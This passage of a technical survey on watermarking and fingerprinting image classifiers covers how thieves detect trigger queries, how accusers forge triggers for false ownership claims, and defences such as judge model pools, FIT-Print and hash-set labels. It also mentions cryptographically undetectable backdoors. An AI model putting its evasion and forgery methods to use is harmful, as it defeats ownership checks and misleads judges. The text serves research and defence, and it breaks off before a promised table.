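An owner can hide the triggers further by mixing in ordinary queries. If m of n queries are triggers and the thief adds up all n scores, the separation is

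0.545 × m / √n

With 100 triggers among 1,000 queries, this is 1.72. Among 10,000 queries it is 0.545, the same as for a single trigger, but the owner has to pay for 9,900 queries that provide no evidence. Spreading the triggers over several accounts has a similar effect if the thief cannot link the accounts. Mixing does little to hide triggers that stand out individually. In the fixed ±2 pattern example, each trigger scores 11 standard deviations above the average ordinary image, and 10,000 ordinary images would hardly ever produce a score above 5.

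A batch of triggers can be recognizable without any detector if the owner assigns them all the same label, as Yang and colleagues do. The stolen model then returns the same class for all 100 trigger queries, whereas a varied batch of ordinary pictures would get about ten answers of each class. Lee and colleagues recommend a single label because it makes a watermark harder to erase, but it also makes the triggers harder to conceal. Sending ordinary queries from the same account would help in this case too.

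A two-sample test also pools evidence, but the tester already knows which source each batch came from. It checks whether some statistic, such as the average detector score, differs between the batches by more than chance would explain. For triggers with a separation of 0.545, comparing 10 triggers with 10 ordinary images typically gives a p-value of about 0.2, and a careless researcher might report that the two do not differ. With 100 of each, the p-value is typically about 0.0001. A non-significant result therefore means little unless the test used enough inputs to detect a difference that would help a thief.

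### How supposedly hidden triggers fared

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested their evasion attack on eleven watermarking schemes, using five datasets for each. The attack's detector was at least 85% accurate for 38 of the 55 marked models. Its accuracy ranged from 79% to 95% for the blind watermark, and from 91% to 100% even for a scheme that used adversarial examples as triggers.

This detector uses the stolen model's answer, as the class-by-class filter of Zhu and colleagues does, because the thief has a separate autoencoder for each class. So it can catch even the relabelled photographs of Namba and Sakuma. In tests with these, it correctly classified 78% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on traffic signs. Lee and colleagues call Namba and Sakuma's scheme robust to evasion because most of the detector's results against it were below their 85% threshold. But an accuracy of 78% is an advantage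 of 0.28, even though the triggers are at distance zero.

Some low detection rates in the same tests may reflect a shortage of training data rather than well-hidden triggers. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in many classes, each autoencoder had only about 25 training images, and detection was generally worse. A thief with more data might detect more triggers.

An audit by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, dealt with models that generate pictures from text. The triggers there are words in a prompt, so no norm ball applies, but the owner faces the same need to hide them. Qi and colleagues examined two watermarks, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark. For every word in a prompt, they used the language model GPT-2 to compute how surprising it is after the preceding words, and divided this by how surprising it is without context. The largest ratio in the prompt then went through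 a function that turns it into a score below 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ratio))

WatermarkDM scored 96.4% and SleeperMark 95.8%. These scores are calculated from a ratio and are not detection rates. A ratio of 0 gives 50%, and a ratio of 1, which means a word is no more surprising in context than out of it, gives 73%. The reported scores correspond to ratios of about 3.3 and 3.1, which suggest an odd word. But the table of results has no scores for ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how often their wording looks just as odd.

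The second part of the audit is easier to interpret. Qi and colleagues generated several pictures from the prompt with the trigger and several without it, and measured how much the trigger changed the variety among them. For WatermarkDM, the change was 93.3%. An owner verifies that watermark by comparing the generated pictures with one fixed reference image, so pictures generated with the trigger should all look alike. The change was only 2.5% for SleeperMark, which hides a string of bits in pictures that otherwise vary as usual. A trigger can thus be exposed by its wording, the model's response, or both.

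Some recent tests of stealth use detectors that were not trained on triggers. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports that two general anomaly detectors flagged at most 38% of its triggers, which is reassuring only if they flagged ordinary inputs about as often. *From Essence to Defense* (2025), which watermarks a service that turns text into numerical vectors, trained its detector on 10,000 normal texts and 10,000 strings of random tokens. A watermark query that passes this detector doesn't look like gibberish, but it may still differ from customers' texts in ways that a thief familiar with the scheme could learn.

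### A protocol for measuring it

The tester should first choose the ordinary data, ideally a sample of what customers send, then resize triggers and ordinary inputs the same way and save them in the same file format. Otherwise the detector may learn to recognise the format. A trigger and its original should both be in the training data or both in the test data, since the detector could otherwise memorise the photograph.

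Next, the detector has to train on triggers from the scheme under test. Lee and colleagues advise evaluators to assume an attacker who knows the algorithm, to search for effective attack settings, and to go beyond MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the blind watermark, such an attacker would train an encoder by the published method. A second test could use intercepted triggers from the owner's encoder, which should be easier to detect. In both tests the detector should have access to the stolen model's layers and outputs, because the thief does. It is better to try several types of detector and judge the scheme by the most successful one.

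If the threat includes people inspecting the inputs, whether they can tell the inputs apart needs a separate test. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such human studies, has each participant rate 106 images, including real and altered ones, on a five-point scale from definitely modified to definitely real. Participants know that there are attention checks. The scale also records how sure people are, which a forced choice does not.

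Results should include the number of trigger queries the owner needs, the number of ordinary queries surrounding them, and the detector's advantage on a whole batch with that mix. Single-query AUC is a useful addition but can be misleading alone. It can be 0.5, the same as random guessing, when ordinary images score either very high or very low and all triggers score in between, a pattern a thief could easily exploit.

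Finally, the results need error bars. With 500 triggers and 500 ordinary images in the test set, a measured AUC of 0.50 has a 95% margin of about 0.036 either way. The true value could therefore be 0.536, which under the assumptions used above would let a thief recognise a batch of 100 triggers 74% of the time. To rule out a success rate above 55%, the tester would need nearly 13,000 triggers and as many ordinary images, which is more than the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Those triggers should also come from several encoders trained with different random seeds, because even a large sample from one encoder is weak evidence about another.

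## Can any test separate forged triggers from honest ones?

A judge could stop false claims by rejecting forged triggers before counting any answers, but forged triggers are hard to tell from honest ones. Both are ordinary photographs with small changes and wrong labels, so a test that recognises altered photographs would reject honest accusers along with dishonest ones. The test would also help thieves spot an honest owner's queries, and the judge can hardly keep it secret because both parties to a dispute will want to check it.

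The judge therefore needs a test that flags forged triggers but passes honest ones. Suppose honest triggers are hidden so well that every practical test flags them at a rate within 10 percentage points of its rate for ordinary photographs. If the judge's test flags 90% of forged triggers and 5% of honest ones, it can flag at most 15% of ordinary photographs, which makes it a good detector of adversarial examples. The better honest triggers are hidden, the closer the judge's problem comes to detecting adversarial examples in general, which has proved very hard.

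Liu and colleagues argue that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples. Their argument applies to a judge who decides by counting the models' answers on the trigger set, so a judge with other information might do better.

### Differences a judge could use

Honest and forged triggers differ most clearly in how often independent models give the assigned label. A judge could check this on models trained for the purpose. The check would reveal nothing new to thieves, who can already use the same difference to evade verification, as in the voting attack of Hitaj and Mancini.

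The search for a forged trigger may also leave traces in the pixels. Liu and colleagues' search changes pixel values in steps of about 8 levels and caps the total change at 16, so the total changes should cluster at a few amounts, such as 16, 8 or 1. The blind watermark's encoder has no fixed step, and its typical change on CIFAR-10 is only about 4 levels. A judge who has the original images can see this difference by subtracting them from the triggers, which a thief who has only the queries cannot do.

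This would catch a careless forger, but a careful one could vary the step size at random and penalize large changes during the search, as the honest encoder's training does. The forged triggers might then transfer less well, but no published experiment shows by how much.

Other traces may appear in the network's activations (internal values). For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, selected up to 256 activations from an image classifier's later layers that best separated genuine images of that class from adversarial images the classifier had mistaken for it. Such differences exist when the attacker ignores them, but an attacker who knows about them can account for them when searching for adversarial images. A simple activation-based detector accepted 98% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images made to get past it.

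### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt that detecting altered inputs is easier than classifying them correctly. A detector here is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the true class or refuses. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2.

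The new classifier receives an image x̂, which may be an altered version of x, and works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a class, the classifier returns that class.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that image.
3. If it finds none, it returns a random class.

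Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must then succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but this does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is still within the distance at which the detector is robust. Since the detector accepted x′, it must have given the true class. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

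The construction is far too slow to use. With ε at 16 levels, step 2 covers all images within 8 levels of x̂. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can then take up to 17 levels, so there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidates. But the construction needs no training data beyond the detector's, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. A detector that implies a record-breaking classifier is therefore suspicious even if nobody could run that classifier.

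Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different class to any image within ε/2 of it, so it also rejects ordinary photographs on which the classifier is not robust.

### The limit at 16 levels

For forged triggers with ε = 16/255, the theorem leads to classifiers robust at 8/255, the standard setting of RobustBench. This public leaderboard tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024. The most robust one classified 75.28% of test images correctly under attack and 93.6% without. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on the same leaderboard. A stronger attack could lower either model's score, so 75% is best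 treated as an upper estimate.

If a detector were robust at 16/255 on more than about 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs, it would therefore imply a better classifier than any on that list. Tramèr converts a detector's usual error rates into this measure with

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false alarms − missed attacks − ordinary errors

With 5% false alarms and 6% ordinary errors, a detector that missed fewer than about 14% of attacks would pass the 75% mark. The theorem does not rule out such a detector, but it does mean that a claim to have built one deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have built a record-breaking classifier.

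Even with a miss rate of 14% and a judge who sees 100 triggers at once, robust accuracy is a poor guide to the judge's risk, because it is an average over photographs and a forger can choose which photographs to submit. If the detector is robust on 75% of photographs, a forger who starts with 10,000 has about 2,500 on which an attack can succeed, and needs only 100. At 99%, there would still be 100. Not all of these photographs will work, because the forger also needs triggers that transfer to models nobody has trained yet.

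A more basic problem for the judge is that a detector robust in Tramèr's sense cannot accept honest triggers with their assigned labels. An honest trigger in the ball is, like a forged one, an altered photograph with a wrong label, so the detector either rejects it or returns its true class. Such a detector would help a thief, because a service that used it would hardly ever return an assigned label.

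### How detectors have fared

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. The reported results of 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best ones known at the time. For CIFAR-10 under the max-norm, the comparison looked like this:

| Detector published in | Bound ε | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
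| 2019 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 2018 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 2019 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

The last two results imply classifiers with at least 80% robust accuracy at perturbation bounds of 10/255 and 13/255. That would still be remarkable today, because the best model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75% at the easier bound of 8/255.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these detectors had faced only fixed attacks, which were made to fool the classifier without regard to the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the detector and includes its score in the search. The results look very different for defences with a proof that no attack within the bound can succeed. The best such detector that Tramèr found was robust on 32% of photographs at 16/255, and the best classifier was robust on 33% at 8/255, which is almost exactly what one would expect from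 the theorem.

Adaptive attacks have a long record of success. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in an early study. Later work circumvented seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and another evaluation broke all thirteen defences it tested from 2018 to 2020. Many of these later defences were not detectors. Adversarial training has held up, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and protects poorly against kinds of change not included in the training.

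The most recent results are somewhat better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far built a detector from two networks, an ordinary classifier and a verifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on adversarial images designed to fool both. The detector rejects an image when the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's predicted class. They attacked this detector and four standard ones with perturbations of up to 8/255, each time with full knowledge of the detector. They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of ordinary images.

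| Detector on CIFAR-10 | AUC | Adversarial images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.03 | 99.4% |
| Energy (a score from all the classifier's outputs) | 0.02 | 99.3% |
| Distance between internal features | 0.01 | 100% |
| Activation patterns | 0.03 | 98.0% |
| Verifier | 0.79 | 57.2% |

An AUC near zero means the detector scored the adversarial images as more normal than ordinary photographs. A judge could also reject images that score as too normal, but the attacker would then aim for scores in the middle of the range.

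The verifier's gain came almost entirely from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, attacks got past it 99.8% of the time. The gain also depended on the norm, since the verifier accepted 95.6% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images when the attack limited Euclidean distance instead of the largest change to any one value.

Even with 100 forged triggers, a detector that catches 43% of attacks and rejects 5 or 6% of ordinary images may not give the judge a clear answer, because the forger could again submit only images that pass. The judge would also have to know how the verifier treats honest triggers, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test. The verifier flags wrong answers that a second network does not support, which describes honest triggers fairly well. Forged triggers that transfer well are more likely to fool the second network too. A separately trained verifier might therefore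 flag honest triggers more often than forged ones, which would mislead the judge in the thief's favor.

### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

The failure of detectors in experiments does not prove that better ones are impossible. Głuch and colleagues approach the question through computational complexity and do not use a norm ball. They allow any inputs, as long as the batch of queries as a whole is undetectable. They consider tasks with two classes and measure how often an answer is wrong, where e is the acceptable error rate of a normal model.

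In their version of a watermark, the accuser produces a model and a batch of queries. The suspect receives both and has to answer the queries. Besides the queries being undetectable, three conditions apply:

- The accuser's model has an error rate of at most e on ordinary data.
- Someone who trains a model from scratch by a specified procedure can answer the queries with an error rate of at most 2e.
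- A suspect with limited computing power who has the accuser's model cannot keep the error rate on the queries down to 2e.

A false claim violates the second condition, which Głuch and colleagues call uniqueness. This condition is weaker than an innocent suspect would want, because it protects only people who use the specified procedure, not everyone who trains a model independently. It also limits how powerful a thief the watermark can withstand, because a thief with as much computing power as the accuser could train a model from scratch and use it to answer the queries.

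An adversarial defence reverses the roles. The defender trains a model and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of queries. If the queries are ordinary, the defender must not raise an alarm. If they are not, either the model's error rate must be at most 7e or the defender must raise an alarm. A thief with such a defence could recognise that an owner was testing the model.

In a transferable attack, the attacker sends queries without having seen the defender's model. No test of a given size can tell the queries from ordinary data, yet every defender within a given budget answers more than a fraction 2e of them wrong. An ideal forged trigger set would do the same. On tasks with more than two classes, the wrong answers would also have to match the assigned labels.

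The theorem says that every learnable task has at least one of the three. With computing budgets counted in the logic gates of a circuit, the options for a budget S are:

- a watermark from an accuser with S gates that holds against suspects with fewer than about √S / log S;
- a defence with about S gates that holds against attackers with fewer than about √S / log S;
- a transferable attack with S gates against defenders with S gates.

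With a trillion gates, √S / log S is only about 25,000, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants. Głuch and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that a defender should expect to need roughly the square of the attacker's computing power.

### The game behind the theorem

The proof sets up a game between an accuser who designs watermarks and a suspect who tries to defeat them. Each player chooses a circuit of limited size. The accuser's circuit produces a model and queries. In half of the rounds, the suspect's circuit receives ordinary data instead of the accuser's queries. It returns answers and guesses which of the two it received.

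The suspect scores in any round where the accuser's model is inaccurate. Otherwise, the rule depends on where the queries come from. If they come from the accuser, the suspect scores by answering them well or by recognising the test. If they are ordinary, it must both answer well and not suspect a test to score. One player's gain is the other's loss, so by a theorem of von Neumann both have an optimal strategy, which may involve choosing among circuits at random. The suspect's average score when both play optimally is called the value of the game.

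If the value is at least 19/24, the defender can turn the suspect's optimal strategy into a defence. The defender trains an ordinary model, runs the suspect's strategy on the incoming queries, and raises an alarm if the strategy detects a test or if its answers differ from the model's on more than a fraction 3e of the queries. If there is no alarm and the strategy's error rate is at most 2e, the model's error rate is at most 5e, below the allowed 7e.

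If the value is lower, the accuser's optimal strategy produces queries that suspects neither answer well nor recognise often enough. These queries are a watermark if models trained from scratch can answer them, and a transferable attack if they cannot. Liu and colleagues' forgery differs from an honest watermark in much the same way.

The square root comes from the random choice among circuits. An optimal strategy could mix an enormous number of them, but a result by Lipton and Young shows that a mixture of roughly s log s circuits of s gates each is nearly as good. A single circuit containing the whole mixture then needs about s² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

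The guarantees in the formal theorem are weak, as the probabilities show.

| Scheme | Event | Probability guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The accuser's model is accurate | at least 42% |
| Watermark | A model trained from scratch answers the queries well | at least 87.5% |
| Watermark | A suspect with the marked model answers them well | at most 79% |
| Defence | Ordinary queries cause no alarm | at least 54% |
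| Defence | An attack causes many errors and no alarm | at most 46% |
| Transferable attack | A defender makes many errors | at least 12.5% |

"Undetectable" is also a loose term here, since the formal definition allows a test that correctly guesses about 70% of the time whether a batch came from the accuser. No court could rely on a watermark that a thief may defeat four times out of five. The theorem also establishes only that one of the three schemes exists for at least a third of all input sizes.

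### Hard questions under encryption

Głuch and colleagues construct a transferable attack using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. It is not obvious that such an attack can exist, because harder queries should be easier to tell apart from ordinary data.

In this task, a hidden line through the centre of a circle divides the points on the circle into two classes. Half of the data consists of plain points with their classes, and the other half of encrypted points with encrypted classes. The attacker learns from the plain points roughly where the line runs, encrypts points very close to it, and mixes these with ordinary plain points in the usual proportion.

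Without the key, a defender cannot tell that the encrypted points are unusually hard, because encryptions of any two points look alike. The defender can compute an encrypted answer, but must know the line's position very precisely to get it right. For example, if e = 1%, the defender's budget might allow an error rate over the whole circle no lower than 10e², or 0.1%. These errors lie next to the line. If the attacker draws the encrypted points from the 1% of the circle nearest the line, the defender gets about 10% of them wrong. Those points make up half the batch, so the error rate on the batch is about 5%, well above the limit of 2e, or 2%.

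The attacker needs the plain points to find out which points are hard, and the encrypted ones to keep the defender from seeing that the queries cluster around the line.

In the formal result, the attacker may use about 1,000/e^1.3 gates and the defender has 1/(100e²). With these constants, the attacker needs fewer gates than the defender only when e is below about 7 in 100 million. The example also falls outside the setting of the main theorem, because one encrypted question has many valid encrypted answers. It therefore does not settle whether ordinary two-class tasks ever need the third option.

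Głuch and colleagues prove that the link to cryptography extends to any task with a transferable attack. Such a task provides two sources of data that differ substantially but that no test of a given size can tell apart. Cryptographers use such pairs to build pseudorandom generators, but the usual construction may not work here because sampling from the pair requires access to the task's data.

The proof that the two sources differ relies on training an ordinary model, running it on the queries and comparing its answers with the true classes. The model makes few errors on ordinary queries and many on the attack's queries. A test given only the inputs can't make this comparison because it lacks the true classes, but a judge can often identify them by looking at the photographs.

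### Tasks simple enough for a defence

Głuch and colleagues prove that a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power for tasks whose classifiers come from a family with a small VC-dimension. VC-dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign classes in every possible combination. For example, lines through the centre of a circle have a VC-dimension of 2.

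The defender trains a model on N labelled examples, where

N = d log² d / e³

and d is the VC-dimension. When a batch of queries arrives, the defender runs an existing algorithm called Rejectron, which compares the batch with the training data and may decline to classify some of the queries. On ordinary data it declines very few. On any other batch it may decline many, but it makes few mistakes on the rest. The defender raises an alarm if it declines more than two thirds of e.

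This is of little use for neural networks. If d were a million and e were 1%, N would be more than 100 trillion. The batch of queries would have to be just as large, but a trigger set may contain only 100 triggers.

They also construct a watermark for a task with bounded VC-dimension. The inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100d², and exactly d of them have the correct label "positive". The accuser finds some of these d numbers, trains a model to label them negative, and uses them as queries. Nearly all numbers are correctly labeled negative, so a suspect who has seen only a few examples notices nothing odd when the model labels every query negative.

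The proof that an independent model would pass appears to have a gap. It treats the queries as random numbers, but these are all positive. A model trained from scratch on a fresh sample would almost never have seen them and would probably call them negative too. The accuser could then win a false claim with a trigger set meant to be honest.

### From circuits to photographs

The theorem doesn't establish which of the three schemes exists for a photograph dataset like CIFAR-10 at a realistic budget. Finding out would require solving a game over all circuits of a given size. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and using methods that explore large games step by step, but they report no experiments.

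The theorem also concerns resemblance to the data as a whole, while a norm ball limits the distance to one original. An input can meet either condition without the other, as the fixed ±2 pattern and the fresh photograph do. So proving that some undetectable attack exists would not prove that one exists within 16 levels of a given photograph.

The encrypted example does not establish a transferable attack on natural images either, because photographs contain no encrypted half where an attacker could hide hard cases. The forged triggers of Liu and colleagues have also not met the definition. Nobody has tested whether they pass as ordinary data. A transferable attack also has to defeat every defender within the budget, and an adversarially trained model resisted most of these triggers on CIFAR-10.

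According to Głuch and colleagues, Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography in 2022 to prove a stronger result about hiding backdoors, showing that whoever trains a classifier can plant one that no observer with limited computing power can find. One version uses digital signatures, and another stays hidden even from someone who can see the whole model and its training data. Some of these backdoors disappear under simple defences similar to randomized smoothing, which combines a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input. The result concerns what an inspector can learn from the model, so a thief might still recognise the trigger inputs when they arrive as queries.

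Suppose, though, that honest and forged triggers both pass for ordinary data on every practical test. If the rate at which a test flags each kind is within 2 percentage points of its rate for ordinary data, its rates for the two kinds differ by at most 4 points. The judge could not then reliably identify the honest accuser with any practical test of the images alone, and would need information that the images do not contain, such as their true classes, the originals, or a record of how the accuser made them.

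## Which changes to verification keep forged triggers out?

To forge a trigger, an accuser must know which label it should produce and be able to adjust its pixels until other people's models produce that label. Some remedies prevent this adjustment. Others allow it but check the finished triggers on models that aren't stolen, or make the suspect's model more robust to perturbed inputs.

### Trying the triggers on the judge's own models

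The judge can train several independent models for the same task and test the disputed triggers on them, since only forged triggers should work on them. Liu and colleagues propose that the judge reject a claim if the triggers would mark all of these models as stolen. The difference should be easy to see for the blind watermark on CIFAR-10, where forged triggers scored at least 94.3% on independent models and honest ones scored at most 23%.

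The rule is weaker than it needs to be because it rejects a trigger set only if the set fools all the models in the judge's pool. In the transfer tests of Wang and colleagues, the strongest attack fooled a VGG-16 84.6% of the time but a vision transformer only 46.3%. If the pool contained both designs, a forged set might fail on the transformer, and the false claim against the owner of a VGG-16 would then be accepted.

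A judge could instead ask whether the suspect's model stands out. Suppose it is independent, and no more similar to the source model than the judge's own k models are. Then it is equally likely to take any place when the judge ranks all the models by trigger accuracy. If ties count in the suspect's favour, it comes out on top with a probability of at most

1 / (k + 1)

With 19 models, an innocent suspect would lose at most 5% of the time, however well the forged triggers transfer. Liu and colleagues needed 18 minutes to train each CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, training 19 takes under six hours, and training the 99 needed for a 1% risk takes about 30 hours. If a model costs millions to train, training even one more is not feasible. The calculation also doesn't hold if the suspect's model resembles the source model for an innocent reason, such as both companies having started from the same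 public network.

A guilty suspect benefits whenever honest triggers also work on independent models. In the scheme of Pautov and colleagues, they did so more than half the time, so a judge with a 50% threshold would dismiss honest claims as forgeries. If the judge saves money by collecting public models for the pool, a thief can also publish a few altered copies of the stolen model under other names. The honest triggers will work on those copies and look forged.

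Liu and colleagues worry more about the accuser, who could use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models respond. The accuser could then make triggers that fail on those models but still work on the suspect's model. They suggest that the judge limit the number of disputes or charge for them. Training new models for each dispute would also help, but it would take more computation.

These changes work only if dates show that the triggers were made before the accuser could query the suspect's finished model. Otherwise, the accuser can make triggers that fool only that model, using the condition that Lukas and colleagues introduced to keep their fingerprints from working on independent models. The judge's models would then give ordinary answers, and the forged triggers would look genuine.

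### Letting the judge make the triggers

An accuser who cannot change a trigger's pixels cannot optimise them to forge a watermark. If the triggers do not depend on the model, as with abstract images, the judge picks the triggers and labels and gives them to the owner, who trains the model on them. If the triggers do depend on the model, the owner has to submit the model first.

The judge has to supply the finished trigger images. If the judge chose only the photographs and the wrong labels, a forger could still perturb the photographs to get those labels from the model. For the blind watermark, the judge would therefore have to run the encoder, which is normally trained together with the owner's classifier.

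Every owner then has to deal with the judge for every model, although Liu and colleagues expect few owners ever to bring a dispute. The judge also holds every owner's secret triggers, and if these leaked, thieves would know exactly which queries to filter.

Fingerprints take less computation to handle in this way because they come from a finished model. The owner commits only to an identity and a model, and the judge generates the triggers if a dispute arises. But a dishonest accuser controls the source model and could train it so that adversarial examples made on it transfer unusually well to other models. The judge would then have to reject triggers that also work on independent models, which would again require the computation to train those models.

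### Proving that the accuser followed the procedure

Verifiable computation lets one party run a program and produce a proof that the output is correct. Others can check this proof much faster than they could rerun the program. An accuser could use it to prove that the trigger set came from the published procedure.

Liu and colleagues explain why this does not work for watermarks. In the procedure of Adi and colleagues, the owner first chooses some images and wrong labels, and a proof can only cover the steps after that choice. A forger can optimise the images beforehand, present them as the chosen ones, and truthfully prove that every later step was correct. To prevent this, the rules would have to leave the accuser no choice of images, for instance by drawing them from a public collection using random numbers published after the accuser has committed to everything else.

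For fingerprints, the proof can cover the search for triggers, since that search starts from the source model. It would also have to cover that model's training, because the accuser could otherwise manipulate it. Liu and colleagues describe the resources needed for such a proof as overwhelming.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed, uses no triggers. The owner keeps intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, so that a judge can repeat the training. This shows who trained the model, but it helps only if the suspect model is identical to the owner's, and a thief can easily make small changes. Zhang and colleagues later forged records that passed verification, with less work than the original training took.

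Signed queries suit only DAWN, which takes its triggers from customers' queries. If customers sign what they send, the accuser cannot alter the images afterwards. But a customer who works with the accuser can still sign images that the accuser has perturbed. Liu and colleagues consider punishing customers who do this, but doubt that it would always be realistic. Signing each query is also burdensome, so customers would periodically sign a single code for a whole batch.

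### Making the suspect's model harder to fool

A model owner who fears false claims can use adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained the suspect's CIFAR-10 model for 20 passes on images perturbed by up to 16 levels. Trigger accuracy on the forged set was then 32.5%, well below the blind watermark's mixed threshold of 61.5%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training generally takes 3 to 30 times as long as normal training.

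The burden therefore falls on the innocent party before anyone has made an accusation. The test also covered only forgeries without a prescribed label, and Liu and colleagues do not report what happens if the forger adds adversarially trained models to the stand-ins, which would be an obvious response.

A forger could use a larger ε than the suspect trained for, but the judge can reject triggers that lie outside the norm ball. Suspects can use this limit to decide how large a perturbation to train for, and adversarial training then prevents many of the forgeries that stay within it.

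### Matching a registered signature

Shao and colleagues say their own false claims succeeded because the judge checks only whether two models respond similarly. Their remedy, FIT-Print, requires the responses to encode a particular signature. The owner registers the source model, the test images and the signature with a trusted third party, which dates the record. In their experiments, the signature was a 256-bit logo of a file and a pen, made up of 16 × 16 black or white squares.

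The owner perturbs the images until the source model's responses reproduce the signature, and includes altered copies of the model in the search so that stolen copies will reproduce it too. One version, FIT-ModelDiff, gets each bit from the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for a perturbed image and its original. The bit is +1 if the similarity is at least 0.924 and −1 otherwise. The other version, FIT-LIME, divides an image into 256 blocks, hides random selections of them, and estimates how much each block affects the model's uncertainty. The sign of each estimate is one bit.

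The judge counts the wrong bits. If an unrelated model's bits were coin tosses, the chance of at most e errors in k bits would be

Σ C(k, d) / 2ᵏ, summed over d from 0 to e

where C(k, d) is the number of ways to choose d bits out of k. Shao and colleagues set the limit so that this chance is at most one in a billion. With 256 bits that allows 80 errors, an error rate just under 0.316.

FIT-Print recognised all 48 stolen copies, including those made by fine-tuning, imitation and transfer to a new task, and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with unrelated models. Those comparisons reuse the same 48 models, so they are weaker evidence than 144 independent ones would be. When the service returned only its top answer, the method still made no mistakes on the kinds of theft tested, but the margin shrank. In that setting, unrelated models got 37% of the bits wrong on average with FIT-ModelDiff,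 against a limit of 31.6%. Preparing the images took less than 0.6 hours, even for a large vision transformer.

Shao and colleagues also tested an adaptive false claim, in which the false claimant adds independent models to the search so that the signature will appear on them too. The error rates on unrelated models hardly changed and stayed above the limit. They offer no formal proof of resistance, and no institution yet keeps the register they need. They also do not know whether the method works for models with random outputs, such as image generators.

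The formula for FIT-ModelDiff suggests an easier attack than the one in the adaptive test. An unperturbed image has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself, so it gives +1 on every model. A forger who registers a signature with at most 80 bits of −1 could leave all the images unchanged and claim any model. If the rules require 128 bits of each kind, the forger can leave half the images unchanged and needs the right response on only 48 of the other 128. For those, any perturbation that substantially changes an unrelated model's output will do, and ordinary transferable adversarial examples often achieve that. The adaptive test changed the models used in the search, but not how the forger picks the signature or divides up the images. FIT-LIME has no such default response, so it may be safer.

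The one-in-a-billion figure has the same weakness as Adi and colleagues' proof. It is the chance of passing verification by accident, and doesn't account for someone who has optimised the images.

A trigger-set watermark already has something like a registered signature, since every trigger comes with an assigned label. Shao and colleagues expect targeted examples to transfer poorly, which may be true with 256 bits. But in ten-class tasks, the forgeries of Liu and colleagues also worked when they targeted particular labels. A registered signature therefore adds little protection to a trigger set if the forger knows the labels before working on the pixels.

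*SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the expected response more complex in another way. It protects soft prompts, which are small learned inputs that adapt CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The owner adds some unrelated classes and uses the order in which the model ranks them as the watermark, which leaves the model's normal answer unchanged. Ten extra classes have about 3.6 million possible orders, while a CIFAR-10 trigger has ten possible labels. But independent prompts for CLIP share nearly all of the underlying model and may well rank unrelated classes alike. An accuser who can choose the order could register the one CLIP tends to give anyway, so the number of possible orders protects a suspect only if the accuser doesn't make that choice.

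### Labels that depend on the finished triggers

A hash function can set the labels from the triggers. It turns any file into a short code that changes unpredictably when the file changes, and nobody can work backwards from a code to a file that produces it. The judge can recompute the labels from the triggers and confirm that the accuser did not choose them.

*ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) builds up its scheme in stages, which show that the details matter a great deal. The triggers are ordinary training images, and in the first stage the owner's secret key generates a list of random labels for them. A fraud can pick a key, see the labels, and perturb each image until the model outputs the matching label. The fraud's work grows only in proportion to the number of triggers.

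The next change is to compute each label by hashing the key and the trigger, so that perturbing an image also changes its label. This adds almost no work for a forger, although it looks much safer. The forger first perturbs the image until the model gives a wrong answer, then changes single pixel values by one level until the hash produces that answer. Such small changes rarely affect the model's answer, and with ten classes the forger needs about ten attempts per image.

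In the final version, one hash covers all the triggers together. Changing one pixel in one image now redraws every label in the set, so the fraud has to get enough matches all at once. With s triggers and c classes, the chance that at least m labels match is

P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(s, j) (1/c)ʲ (1 − 1/c)ˢ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to s

For 100 triggers and ten classes, this gives the following.

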